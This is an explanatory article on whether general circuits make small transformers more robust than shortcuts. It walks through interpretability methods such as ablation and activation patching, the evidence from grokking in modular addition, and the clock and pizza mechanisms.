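# Do general circuits make small transformers more robust than shortcuts do?

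## What are circuits, shortcuts and out-of-distribution tests?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts a symbol, usually the next one. Transformers power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers also train very small ones, sometimes with only one or two layers, on artificial tasks such as clock arithmetic or checking that brackets match. Two small models can both score close to 100 per cent on inputs like those they were trained on but score very differently on unfamiliar inputs, such as longer ones.

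The two models may compute their answers differently but happen to agree on the familiar inputs. If so, a researcher who could work out how each model computes its answers might predict which one will fail before testing them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out these computations.

### Inside a small transformer

In a made-up task, a model receives a list of digits and an equals sign, such as "2 4 7 =", and has to output the largest digit. The model processes the input as tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Here, each digit is a token, as is the equals sign. A lookup table called the embedding replaces each token with a vector (a row of numbers), and the model adds information about the token's position in the sequence.

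From then on each position has its own vector, and the layers change it by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

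h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

This leaves out a rescaling step that analysts usually set aside. After the last layer, the final vector is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets an analyst split the model's computation into contributions from individual parts.

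An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. To match the query against each key, the head takes their dot product and divides it by a constant, which gives that key's position a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. The head uses them to average the value vectors, which contain the information it copies, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at the current position.

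One attention head could do nearly all the computation in the digit exercise. Suppose that, at the equals sign, the head gives each digit a score of twice its value and gives the equals sign itself a very low score. For the list 2, 4, 7 the digit scores are 4, 8 and 14, and softmax puts 99.7 per cent of the weight on the 7. The head then copies the 7 to the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer. A transformer with no layers couldn't do the exercise, because its only input at that position would be the equals sign itself.

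The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each unit that applies the nonlinear function is called a neuron. The MLP has no access to other positions. If the exercise were to decide whether the largest digit was odd, a head could fetch the 7 and an MLP could turn "7" into "odd". At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in all these matrices until the correct tokens get high probabilities.

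### Different rules, same score

Now suppose that every training list has three digits, with the largest last. A head that scores positions instead of values, giving 4, 8 and 14 to the first, second and third places, produces exactly the same weights on 2, 4, 7. It also gives the right answer on every other training list. A rule is the input-output function that a model follows, whatever parts compute it. "Report the largest" and "report the last" are different rules, but they fit the training data equally well. On the list 7, 2, 4, a model that follows the first rule answers 7, and a model that follows the second answers 4.

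"Report the third digit" also fits the training lists. It gives the same answer as "report the last" on 7, 2, 4 and can give a different one only on a longer list. An unfamiliar input can therefore distinguish only between rules that give different answers on it, so a model that passes one unfamiliar test may still fail the next.

The usual way of testing a model does not reveal whether it has learned a shortcut. Researchers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is an in-distribution (ID) test, because the test examples are new to the model but come from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs from a different distribution. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right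 or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when location no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to classify by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, because the moons were smaller. Shape, location and pixel count all give the right answer on ID images, so an ID test cannot show which one the network uses.

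OOD tests of small transformers mostly use five kinds of shift:

| Shift | Training inputs | OOD test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Lists of up to 20 digits | Lists of 40 digits |
| Nesting depth | Brackets at most three deep | Brackets six deep |
| Token frequency | Bit strings with about as many 1s as 0s | Bit strings that are nearly all 1s |
| Excluded combinations | Lists with every digit, but never a 3 next to an 8 | Lists with a 3 next to an 8 |
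| Broken correlations | Lists with the largest digit last | Lists with the largest digit anywhere |

Whether held-out inputs make an ID or OOD test depends on how they are chosen. Holding out a random third of all sums of two numbers makes an ID test, even though those sums are new to the model, while holding out every sum in which both numbers exceed 50 makes an OOD test. A test can also involve several shifts at once. More deeply nested brackets tend to need longer strings, and longer strings contain positions that never occurred in training, so a failure on long inputs may have more to do with how the model encodes position than with the rule it learned.

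Broken correlations are the most familiar kind outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

They call such rules shortcuts. These are statistical shortcuts, rules that fit the training data by relying on a regularity that doesn't hold elsewhere. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) instead study computational shortcuts, which take far fewer sequential steps than the obvious step-by-step computation and may be exactly correct. "Report the last" is a shortcut only in the statistical sense. A model that adds a long column of numbers all at once, instead of keeping a running total,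 takes a computational shortcut and can still get every sum right.

### Reading the mechanism

A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces its outputs. Different mechanisms can compute the same rule. For example, one attention head can find the largest digit in a list in a single step, while a deeper model could compare the digits in pairs, layer by layer. A general mechanism computes the intended rule on inputs well beyond those seen in training. The experimenter decides which rule is intended. Answering 4 to the list 7, 2, 4 is a mistake only because the experimenter wanted the largest digit.

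Researchers describe a mechanism by drawing the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs or single neurons, and each edge shows that one node receives another's output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that, according to the researcher, carries out the mechanism.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear example of a circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP labels the opening quote as a quote and records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the label to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

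Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models from the Pythia family on a copying task, where the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". They kept the task fixed while drawing the tokens from bands of common and rare words, and extracted 75 circuits with an automated search. The circuits differed in structure from band to band, but the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits that did the same job. Comparing two circuit diagrams therefore gives only weak evidence about whether two models compute differently.

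Inspecting a head's attention pattern, the table of weights it assigns, can show where the head reads from on a given input, but not whether the answer depends on the information there. One reason, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, is that the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Another is that different heads can have the same pattern. In the digit exercise, the head that tracks value and the head that tracks position have identical patterns on 2, 4, 7.

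The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if computation had stopped there. It shows which answer an analyst can already decode at that layer, but not whether later layers use it. Barez and colleagues add that intermediate vectors may not be in the format the unembedding matrix requires, so the readout can be misleading.

Ablation goes further by removing or neutralising a part of the model and measuring the change in the output. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activation, its activation on another input, or a learned constant. Ablation can establish that a behaviour depends on a part, but only for the replacement used. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push a model into states it never normally enters, in which case the damage may reflect the unusual state more than the part's role. An ablation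 that changes nothing is also ambiguous, since other parts sometimes compensate for the loss. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit only together with a statement of what replaces the activations outside it.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and an altered one, stores the activations, and then repeats one run with a single activation swapped in from the other. Putting an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching can show that the activation at a particular place carries information that changes the output.

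In the digit exercise, a researcher could store the vector for the first digit of 7, 8, 9, just after the embedding, and insert it in the first position of 2, 4, 5. The model that reports the largest digit changes its answer from 5 to 7, while the model that reports the last digit still answers 5. The patched run is equivalent to running the model on 7, 4, 5, which is outside the training distribution even though both original lists are in it. Interventions can distinguish rules that ID scores cannot, partly because they put the model in states that ID inputs don't normally produce.

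Most patching experiments change one site at a time. Such an experiment might show that patching one head raises the correct answer's logit by half a point, but Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that it generally cannot establish whether the patch would still do so after an earlier head changes. They represented candidate mechanisms as cubic polynomials in the outputs of the patched sites, with idealised straight-line connections between the sites. Single-site patching could not detect 30.0 per cent of the dimensions of that class with two sites and 71.4 per cent with five. They then changed two heads together in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. This was the only link they tested this way, and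 they treat the result as exploratory.

Researchers combine these tests to judge faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. When Gao and colleagues froze every node outside their circuits at its average activation, the model could still do the tasks. Its performance collapsed when they ablated only the nodes in the circuit. They still consider such ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Few circuits do as well as theirs, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

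### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* defines a task as a distribution over prompts, a labelling rule that gives the correct answer to every prompt, and a measure of success. In a synthetic task, the labelling rule is a short program that works for a list of forty digits as well as for a list of three, so the correct answers on an OOD test are known. With photographs or ordinary prose, people have to decide what the intended rule requires in unusual cases, and they may disagree.

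The experimenter also controls the data, and so knows exactly what the model was trained on. For example, the training lists can contain exactly one misleading regularity or omit exactly one combination.

Tasks with a known answer can also be used to check the search method. Makou and colleagues worried that their search might miss differences between mechanisms, so they built a task in which one cue means a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt, and another means it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts in six trained models. The search then found circuits that differed in both structure and function, which makes its failure to find such differences in the Pythia models more informative.

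Small models are also easier to analyse. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers, and they expected their findings to carry over to larger models only in part. Because small models take little compute to train, a researcher can train hundreds that differ only in their random starting weights, then test whether those with a given internal pattern generalise better than those without it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) takes this approach, comparing attention patterns with OOD behaviour across many models trained on bracket matching and on forming English questions.

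## Why would a general mechanism make a model more robust?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine two models that behave identically. One relies on sound computation and is "therefore structurally robust", while the other relies on brittle heuristics. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe a stronger assumption as common: that a model succeeds at generalising if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm. Statements like these run together four claims that need different evidence:

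- The definitional claim: a model that computes the right rule on every input is right on every input.
- The predictive claim: what researchers observe inside a model on ID inputs helps them predict its OOD behaviour.
- The causal claim: the mechanism is what makes the model robust, so damaging the mechanism would make the model less robust.
- The legibility claim: circuits that people can understand are more robust than circuits they can't.

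The definitional claim is true whatever the experiments show, so no one can use it to make predictions. Researchers observe only some of a model's parts on some inputs, and the difficulty is inferring whether the model computes the rule on the rest.

The predictive claim could be true even if the causal claim is false. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* compares this to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. Hair colour might help a doctor predict how a patient will respond without affecting the response. Similarly, the paper's bracket-matching models were more likely to judge brackets by how they nest if they had a certain kind of attention head. But in models with one subtype of these heads, OOD accuracy rose when the researchers replaced the heads' attention patterns with uniform attention. The heads were a sign of the nesting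 rule even though their attention patterns interfered with it.

Whether a general mechanism causes robustness matters most to people who want to change a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes finding the components that improve generalisation and rewarding the model during training for relying on them. If those components are only correlated with robustness, this training might produce them without making the model more robust.

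Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* that a classifier with perfect OOD accuracy must have stable circuits, meaning that each class's circuit stays similar across domains and distinct from those of other classes. The proof doesn't show that a model with stable circuits is robust. A model that uses the shortcut of always reporting the last digit in a list can have a perfectly stable circuit too. To predict robustness from circuits, Banerjee and colleagues assume that more robust models have more stable circuits, and then test this assumption. Across 48 image classifiers, their measure of circuit stability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports using circuit stability to rank image classifiers by robustness, but the ranking can't be used to tell which inputs a particular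 model will get wrong.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a researcher finds what looks like a general mechanism and concludes that the model will get unfamiliar inputs right. The argument has five premises:

1. Several rules fit the training data.
2. The model follows one of these rules, and the researcher can identify it.
3. On new inputs, the same parts of the model do the same jobs.
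4. Every intermediate quantity stays in the range where those parts are accurate.
5. The rule is the one that the tester scores as correct.

**Several rules can fit the same training data.** "Report the largest digit" and "report the last digit" both give the right answer on lists that end with their largest digit. Outside toy tasks, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that predictors with the same in-distribution (ID) performance often behaved very differently in real-world settings. The premise would be false if the training data included enough examples to separate the rules, such as lists with the largest digit first, or if the model could learn only one of the rules. In either case, the ID score would show which rule the model followed without anyone having to look inside it.

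A model can follow one rule on familiar strings and another on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. In the bracket experiments, half of the training strings were properly nested and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by either counting brackets or checking how they nest. On OOD strings, some one-layer models did neither and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this heuristic for in-distribution (ID) strings, because it accepts half of those that should be rejected and their ID accuracy was at least 99 per cent. A researcher who had correctly worked out their ID rule would still have predicted the wrong OOD answers.

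Even if a model follows a single rule, in-distribution data may not reveal which one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that must choose a grammatical gender for a doctor when translating English into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and no in-distribution input can distinguish the two.

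Interventions don't always show which mechanism a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Two incompatible algorithms also passed a strict intervention test. However, all of these explanations give the right answer on all four possible inputs to exclusive-or. This ambiguity undermines a prediction only when the competing explanations imply different outputs for an unfamiliar input.

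A model's parts don't always do the same jobs on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In the bracket models, one type of head distinguishes violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far. The head attends to the violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions if it doesn't. None of the OOD strings ended on a violation, so these heads should have attended to the other positions, but a quarter of them consistently attended to the violations.

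Components outside a circuit can also start to matter on OOD data. Barez and colleagues note that these components may handle edge cases. Inputs that were rare in training may make up an entire OOD test, so a circuit that explained nearly all of the model's behavior on ID data may explain very little of it on that test.

**Every quantity stays in range.** Parts can keep their jobs and do them badly. Take the attention head that gives each digit a score of twice its value. On the list 6, 6, 7 the scores are 12, 12 and 14, so softmax gives the 7 about e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as each 6, which comes to 79 per cent of the total. On a list with one 7 and thirty-nine 6s, the weight on the 7 is

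e² / (e² + 39) ≈ 0.16.

The head now copies mostly 6s, and the model gives the wrong answer. The head favours larger digits as strongly as before, but the list is now too long for that preference to determine what the head copies.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a different weakness in trained models. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Much like the head in the digit exercise, the models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the number one below it, then copied what they attended to. Copying was reliable for numbers from about 7 upwards, but not for smaller ones. Only about 0.01 per cent of all lists contain only these smaller numbers, so the models still averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. An OOD test with only small numbers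 would consist entirely of cases where copying is unreliable.

Deeper nesting can cause a similar problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets. The models were nearly perfect on new bracket structures but only about 75 per cent accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training. Accuracy on the deeper strings rose slightly when the researchers made the second-layer head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This suggests that the head sometimes scored the right bracket highest but gave too much attention to other positions.

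How well a general mechanism scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings depends on whether the tester scores by the same rule. In the bracket experiments, the OOD strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an improper order, as in ")(". The researchers scored answers by the nesting rule, so the correct response was to reject every string. A model that counts brackets flawlessly accepts every string and scores zero, but it would have scored 100 per cent if the researchers had scored by counting.

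A low OOD score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a general mechanism. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on these strings, so a score near zero suggests that the model is consistently following some rule. To find out whether a model is systematic, researchers have to work out which rule best fits its answers, then check whether it is the rule they wanted.

A researcher can also correctly predict that a model will fail. Someone who learned from ID data that a model counts brackets could correctly predict that it would score zero on the new strings. That prediction depends on how the model will behave on those strings, but the model's rule doesn't have to match the tester's.

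### Legible circuits and general circuits

A circuit is legible if people can understand it well enough to predict what it will do. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this by asking people to predict a model's behaviour on held-out inputs, with and without the explanation, and comparing their accuracy. A circuit can be general whether or not anyone understands it. All four combinations are possible, as these invented examples for the largest-digit task show:

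| | General | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | One head scores each digit at 20 times its value and copies the winner, which works even on very long lists. | One head copies whichever digit comes last. |
| **Not legible** | Hundreds of neurons each contribute a little. Nobody can say what any of them does, but together they pick out the largest digit in lists of any length. | Thousands of overlapping weights store the answers to the training lists, and the model fails on other lists. |

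The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that image classifiers generalise by using complicated statistical relations among many pixels. They think these relations may be too "gerrymandered" to match any category people recognise, so a classifier could be general without being legible, but they leave this as an empirical question. They discuss new images from the same distribution, so their argument is more about whether general mechanisms must be legible than about OOD robustness.

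Researchers can test the legibility claim by changing how legible a model is while keeping its ID performance about the same. When Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to zero, its circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with comparable training performance. Smaller circuits are easier to read, but they don't necessarily work better on unfamiliar inputs. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare sparse and ordinary models on the same OOD tests.

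Published examples are a poor guide to how common general mechanisms are. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often report results on selected cases where their methods work well. If researchers mostly study tasks with neat rules, and mostly publish the circuits they understood, general mechanisms that are easy to understand will look more common than they are.

### Is the hypothesis circular?

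A sceptic could object that the hypothesis is true by definition. If "general" just means "successful on OOD inputs", then no experiment could show a general mechanism failing on them.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) faces a version of this problem. It describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and defines the generalising ones partly by their good test performance. Its theory is more than a definition because it adds a property that can be measured separately, how large the weights must be to produce a given logit, and uses it to make predictions that could have failed.

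The robustness hypothesis needs the same kind of independent property, and ID evidence can supply one. In the bracket experiments, a head counts as hierarchical if its attention separates violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the ID strings that contain both. This definition doesn't depend on OOD answers, so it is an empirical finding that models with such heads usually follow the nesting rule rather than count brackets. But if researchers chose the threshold that best matched the OOD results, the argument would become circular again. They can avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance or checking it on models that weren't used to choose it.

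Huang and colleagues avoid circularity in a different way, by checking intermediate values rather than answers. Working mainly with an 8-billion-parameter language model, they tested whether it computed the key intermediate values of a known algorithm on each unfamiliar input. In 8 of 10 OOD settings, this test predicted which answers would be right better than the other methods did. But it requires running the model on the unfamiliar input, so it can't forecast from ID data alone how the model will behave.

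An independent definition of generality makes the hypothesis testable, but the hypothesis could still be false. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 proposed measures of how well a network generalises, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. None ranked the pairs better than chance when it had to hold up across the full range of experimental settings.

A model's weights can also provide evidence of generality. Gross and colleagues used computer-assisted proofs to establish a minimum accuracy for their models over all 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers, including lists that never appeared in training. The simplest proof runs the model on every list, which requires no understanding of the mechanism and gives the true average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Shorter proofs use the researchers' account of the attention head to avoid checking every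 list, and allow for the worst case wherever the account is incomplete. One of these guaranteed 95.3 per cent on average, and an even shorter one guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. The guarantees weaken because the account doesn't fully capture what the weights do, and the worst-case errors add up. They also apply only to lists of four. The models have no position vector for a fifth number, so we couldn't infer their behaviour on longer lists even from a perfect guarantee.

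## What does modular addition show about general circuits?

Modular addition works like a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. The value of a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task, mostly with p = 113, and worked out in detail how the models do it.

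The model reads "a b =" and gives its answer at the equals sign. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low. Held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed rise grokking and have since seen it on other tasks, including questions that require combining two facts.

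A memorised table of the training pairs would explain the early stage of training but can't explain the later one, because it has no entries for the held-out pairs.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

The trained model's embedding places the numbers around a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and the attention heads and MLP combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

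cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the angle of the sum. A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, so the model doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. The last matrices then compare this angle with the angle of each possible answer c and give c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when the two angles match.

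With p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and a frequency of 1, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The two angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°.

| Candidate answer c | Angle of c | Gap from 144° | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288° | 144° | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

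With p = 113, each step is only about 3.2°, and the nearest wrong answer scores just 1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015 below the right one. In exact arithmetic, the right answer still scores highest. But to put its logit 10 points ahead, the model would have to multiply all the scores by about 6,500, which takes large weights. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and would make such large ones hard to maintain.

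A higher frequency doesn't help on its own. It produces the same 113 scores in a different order, so some wrong answer still trails by 0.0015. At a frequency of 14, for example, the closest rivals are the numbers eight away from the right answer instead of its neighbours. But because different frequencies have different close rivals, the model can separate the answers by adding several frequencies together:

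logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where αₖ is the weight on frequency k. The main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

### Does the circuit produce the answers?

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these sines and cosines by altering parts of the computation and measuring the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

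The researchers first replaced the model's logits with a weighted sum of cosines at the five key frequencies. This simplified formula did better than the model itself, lowering the loss on held-out pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent. The researchers also deleted the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. These results are strong evidence that the circuit using these sines and cosines, known as the Fourier circuit, produces the right answers on held-out pairs.

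Nanda and colleagues then followed the circuit through training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a model that has memorised its answers, since memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

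For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the data), excluded loss fell along with training loss, which suggests memorisation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose while training and test loss hardly changed. The model was gradually switching from memorised answers to the Fourier circuit. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorisation.

The circuit was therefore forming for thousands of epochs before the held-out score began to improve. This is some support for the predictive claim, but Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished model, and they say they could not predict when the jump would happen.

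### Why training favours the general circuit

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by differences in circuit efficiency, where a more efficient circuit produces the same logit with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional pair it stores, whereas the Fourier circuit handles new pairs with the same weights. With enough training data, the Fourier circuit is more efficient, so weight decay favours it, but the network takes longer to learn it.

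They tested this by isolating the two kinds of circuit. For pure memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which follow no rule. For the general circuit, they used networks that were trained on large datasets and got more than 95 per cent of their logits' size from the trigonometric components. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but the general ones did not.

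If memorising is more efficient for small datasets and the Fourier circuit for large ones, the two must be equally efficient at some critical size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network would lose its general circuit if they continued training it on fewer pairs than that. They trained networks on the full table, then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. They also expected that some networks near the critical size might end up with a mixture of memorising and the general circuit, and at least 6 of 200 runs finished with middling accuracy.

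In ungrokking, further training on a smaller dataset removed the Fourier circuit, even though every example in that dataset was correct and the circuit already answered them all perfectly. A researcher who wanted to predict behaviour from a circuit found earlier would therefore have to check that it was still there after any further training.

A network can also memorise and generalise at the same time. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained two-layer MLPs on 80 per cent of the table, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network learned all the random labels and scored zero on the test pairs. With a little weight decay, it scored almost 100 per cent on both, so it had memorised the random labels and learned the rule. With five times as much weight decay, it retained the rule but not the random labels.

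The efficiency explanation is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent also tends towards efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also links the delay to weight size. For both modular addition and modular multiplication, the delay grew in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the weights' size after memorisation and after grokking. Other researchers place more emphasis on how networks form representations or on the size of the initial weights. These theories differ on why the general circuit forms late, which is a separate question from how far it generalises once formed.

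### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks reach perfect accuracy by a different mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with p = 59. Ordinary one-layer transformers used the mechanism described above, which the paper calls the clock. When the researchers made the attention heads weight every position equally, which makes a transformer work much like an MLP, the network used the other mechanism, called the pizza.

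Both mechanisms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock then multiplies cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The pizza takes the average of the two vectors, which is the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The scores are:

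clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and the candidates get nearly equal scores. The effect is visible even with p = 5 and one frequency:

| Sum | Right answer's lead, clock | Right answer's lead, pizza |
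|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 + 4 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 + 0 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Both mechanisms give the right answer for every pair of numbers, but the pizza mechanism does so by a smaller margin on some pairs. Zhong and colleagues showed this by deleting parts of the embedding. With three circles left, the clock network scored 100 per cent and the pizza network 91.4 per cent. With one circle left, the pizza network scored 32.8 per cent, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The intact network avoids these errors by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

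Here we can tell from the mechanism which pairs will fail first if the network is damaged, which we can't tell from accuracy. But the experiment damaged the network and still used ordinary pairs from the table as inputs, so it doesn't show that a clock would do better than a pizza out of distribution.

Clocks and pizzas may also be unrepresentative. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and at most 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. Many of the others also had perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues did not explain how most of them worked. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions all implement a single abstract algorithm.

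Much of the later research uses MLPs without attention, and its results may not hold for transformers because the circuits differ. Nanda's transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while the two-layer MLPs in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) used all 11 frequencies available with p = 23. Each neuron in these MLPs gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and the noise cancels out when the network adds up hundreds of neurons.

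### The held-out pairs come from the same table

The near-perfect scores in these experiments are in-distribution results. Nanda and colleagues chose their training pairs at random, so each number appeared first in about 34 training pairs and second in about 34. For roughly 30 per cent of the held-out pairs, the training data also contained the same two numbers in reverse order. The model was never tested on new numbers, longer sums or a whole region of combinations missing from the training data.

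*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) shows this problem in ordinary addition. When the researchers hold out a random fifth of all two-digit sums, a simple procedure that recombines the single-digit steps seen in training gets every held-out sum right. The procedure fails when the researchers hold out sums by their structure, for example by how the digits carry.

For two numbers and p = 113, the addition table contains every possible input, so researchers can check the Fourier circuit on all of them, which gives a much stronger guarantee than most circuits have. To test whether the circuit helps under a real distribution shift, researchers have to change the kind of sum or leave a region of the table out of training.

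### Adding more numbers

Any number of angles can be added, so the Fourier rule should work for sums of any length. Nanda's model can't be tested on longer sums because it has position vectors for only three tokens. Huang and Li (2025) avoided this problem in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* by using two-layer MLPs whose input is a count of how often each number appears in the sum. They compared networks whose neurons compute a sine with networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

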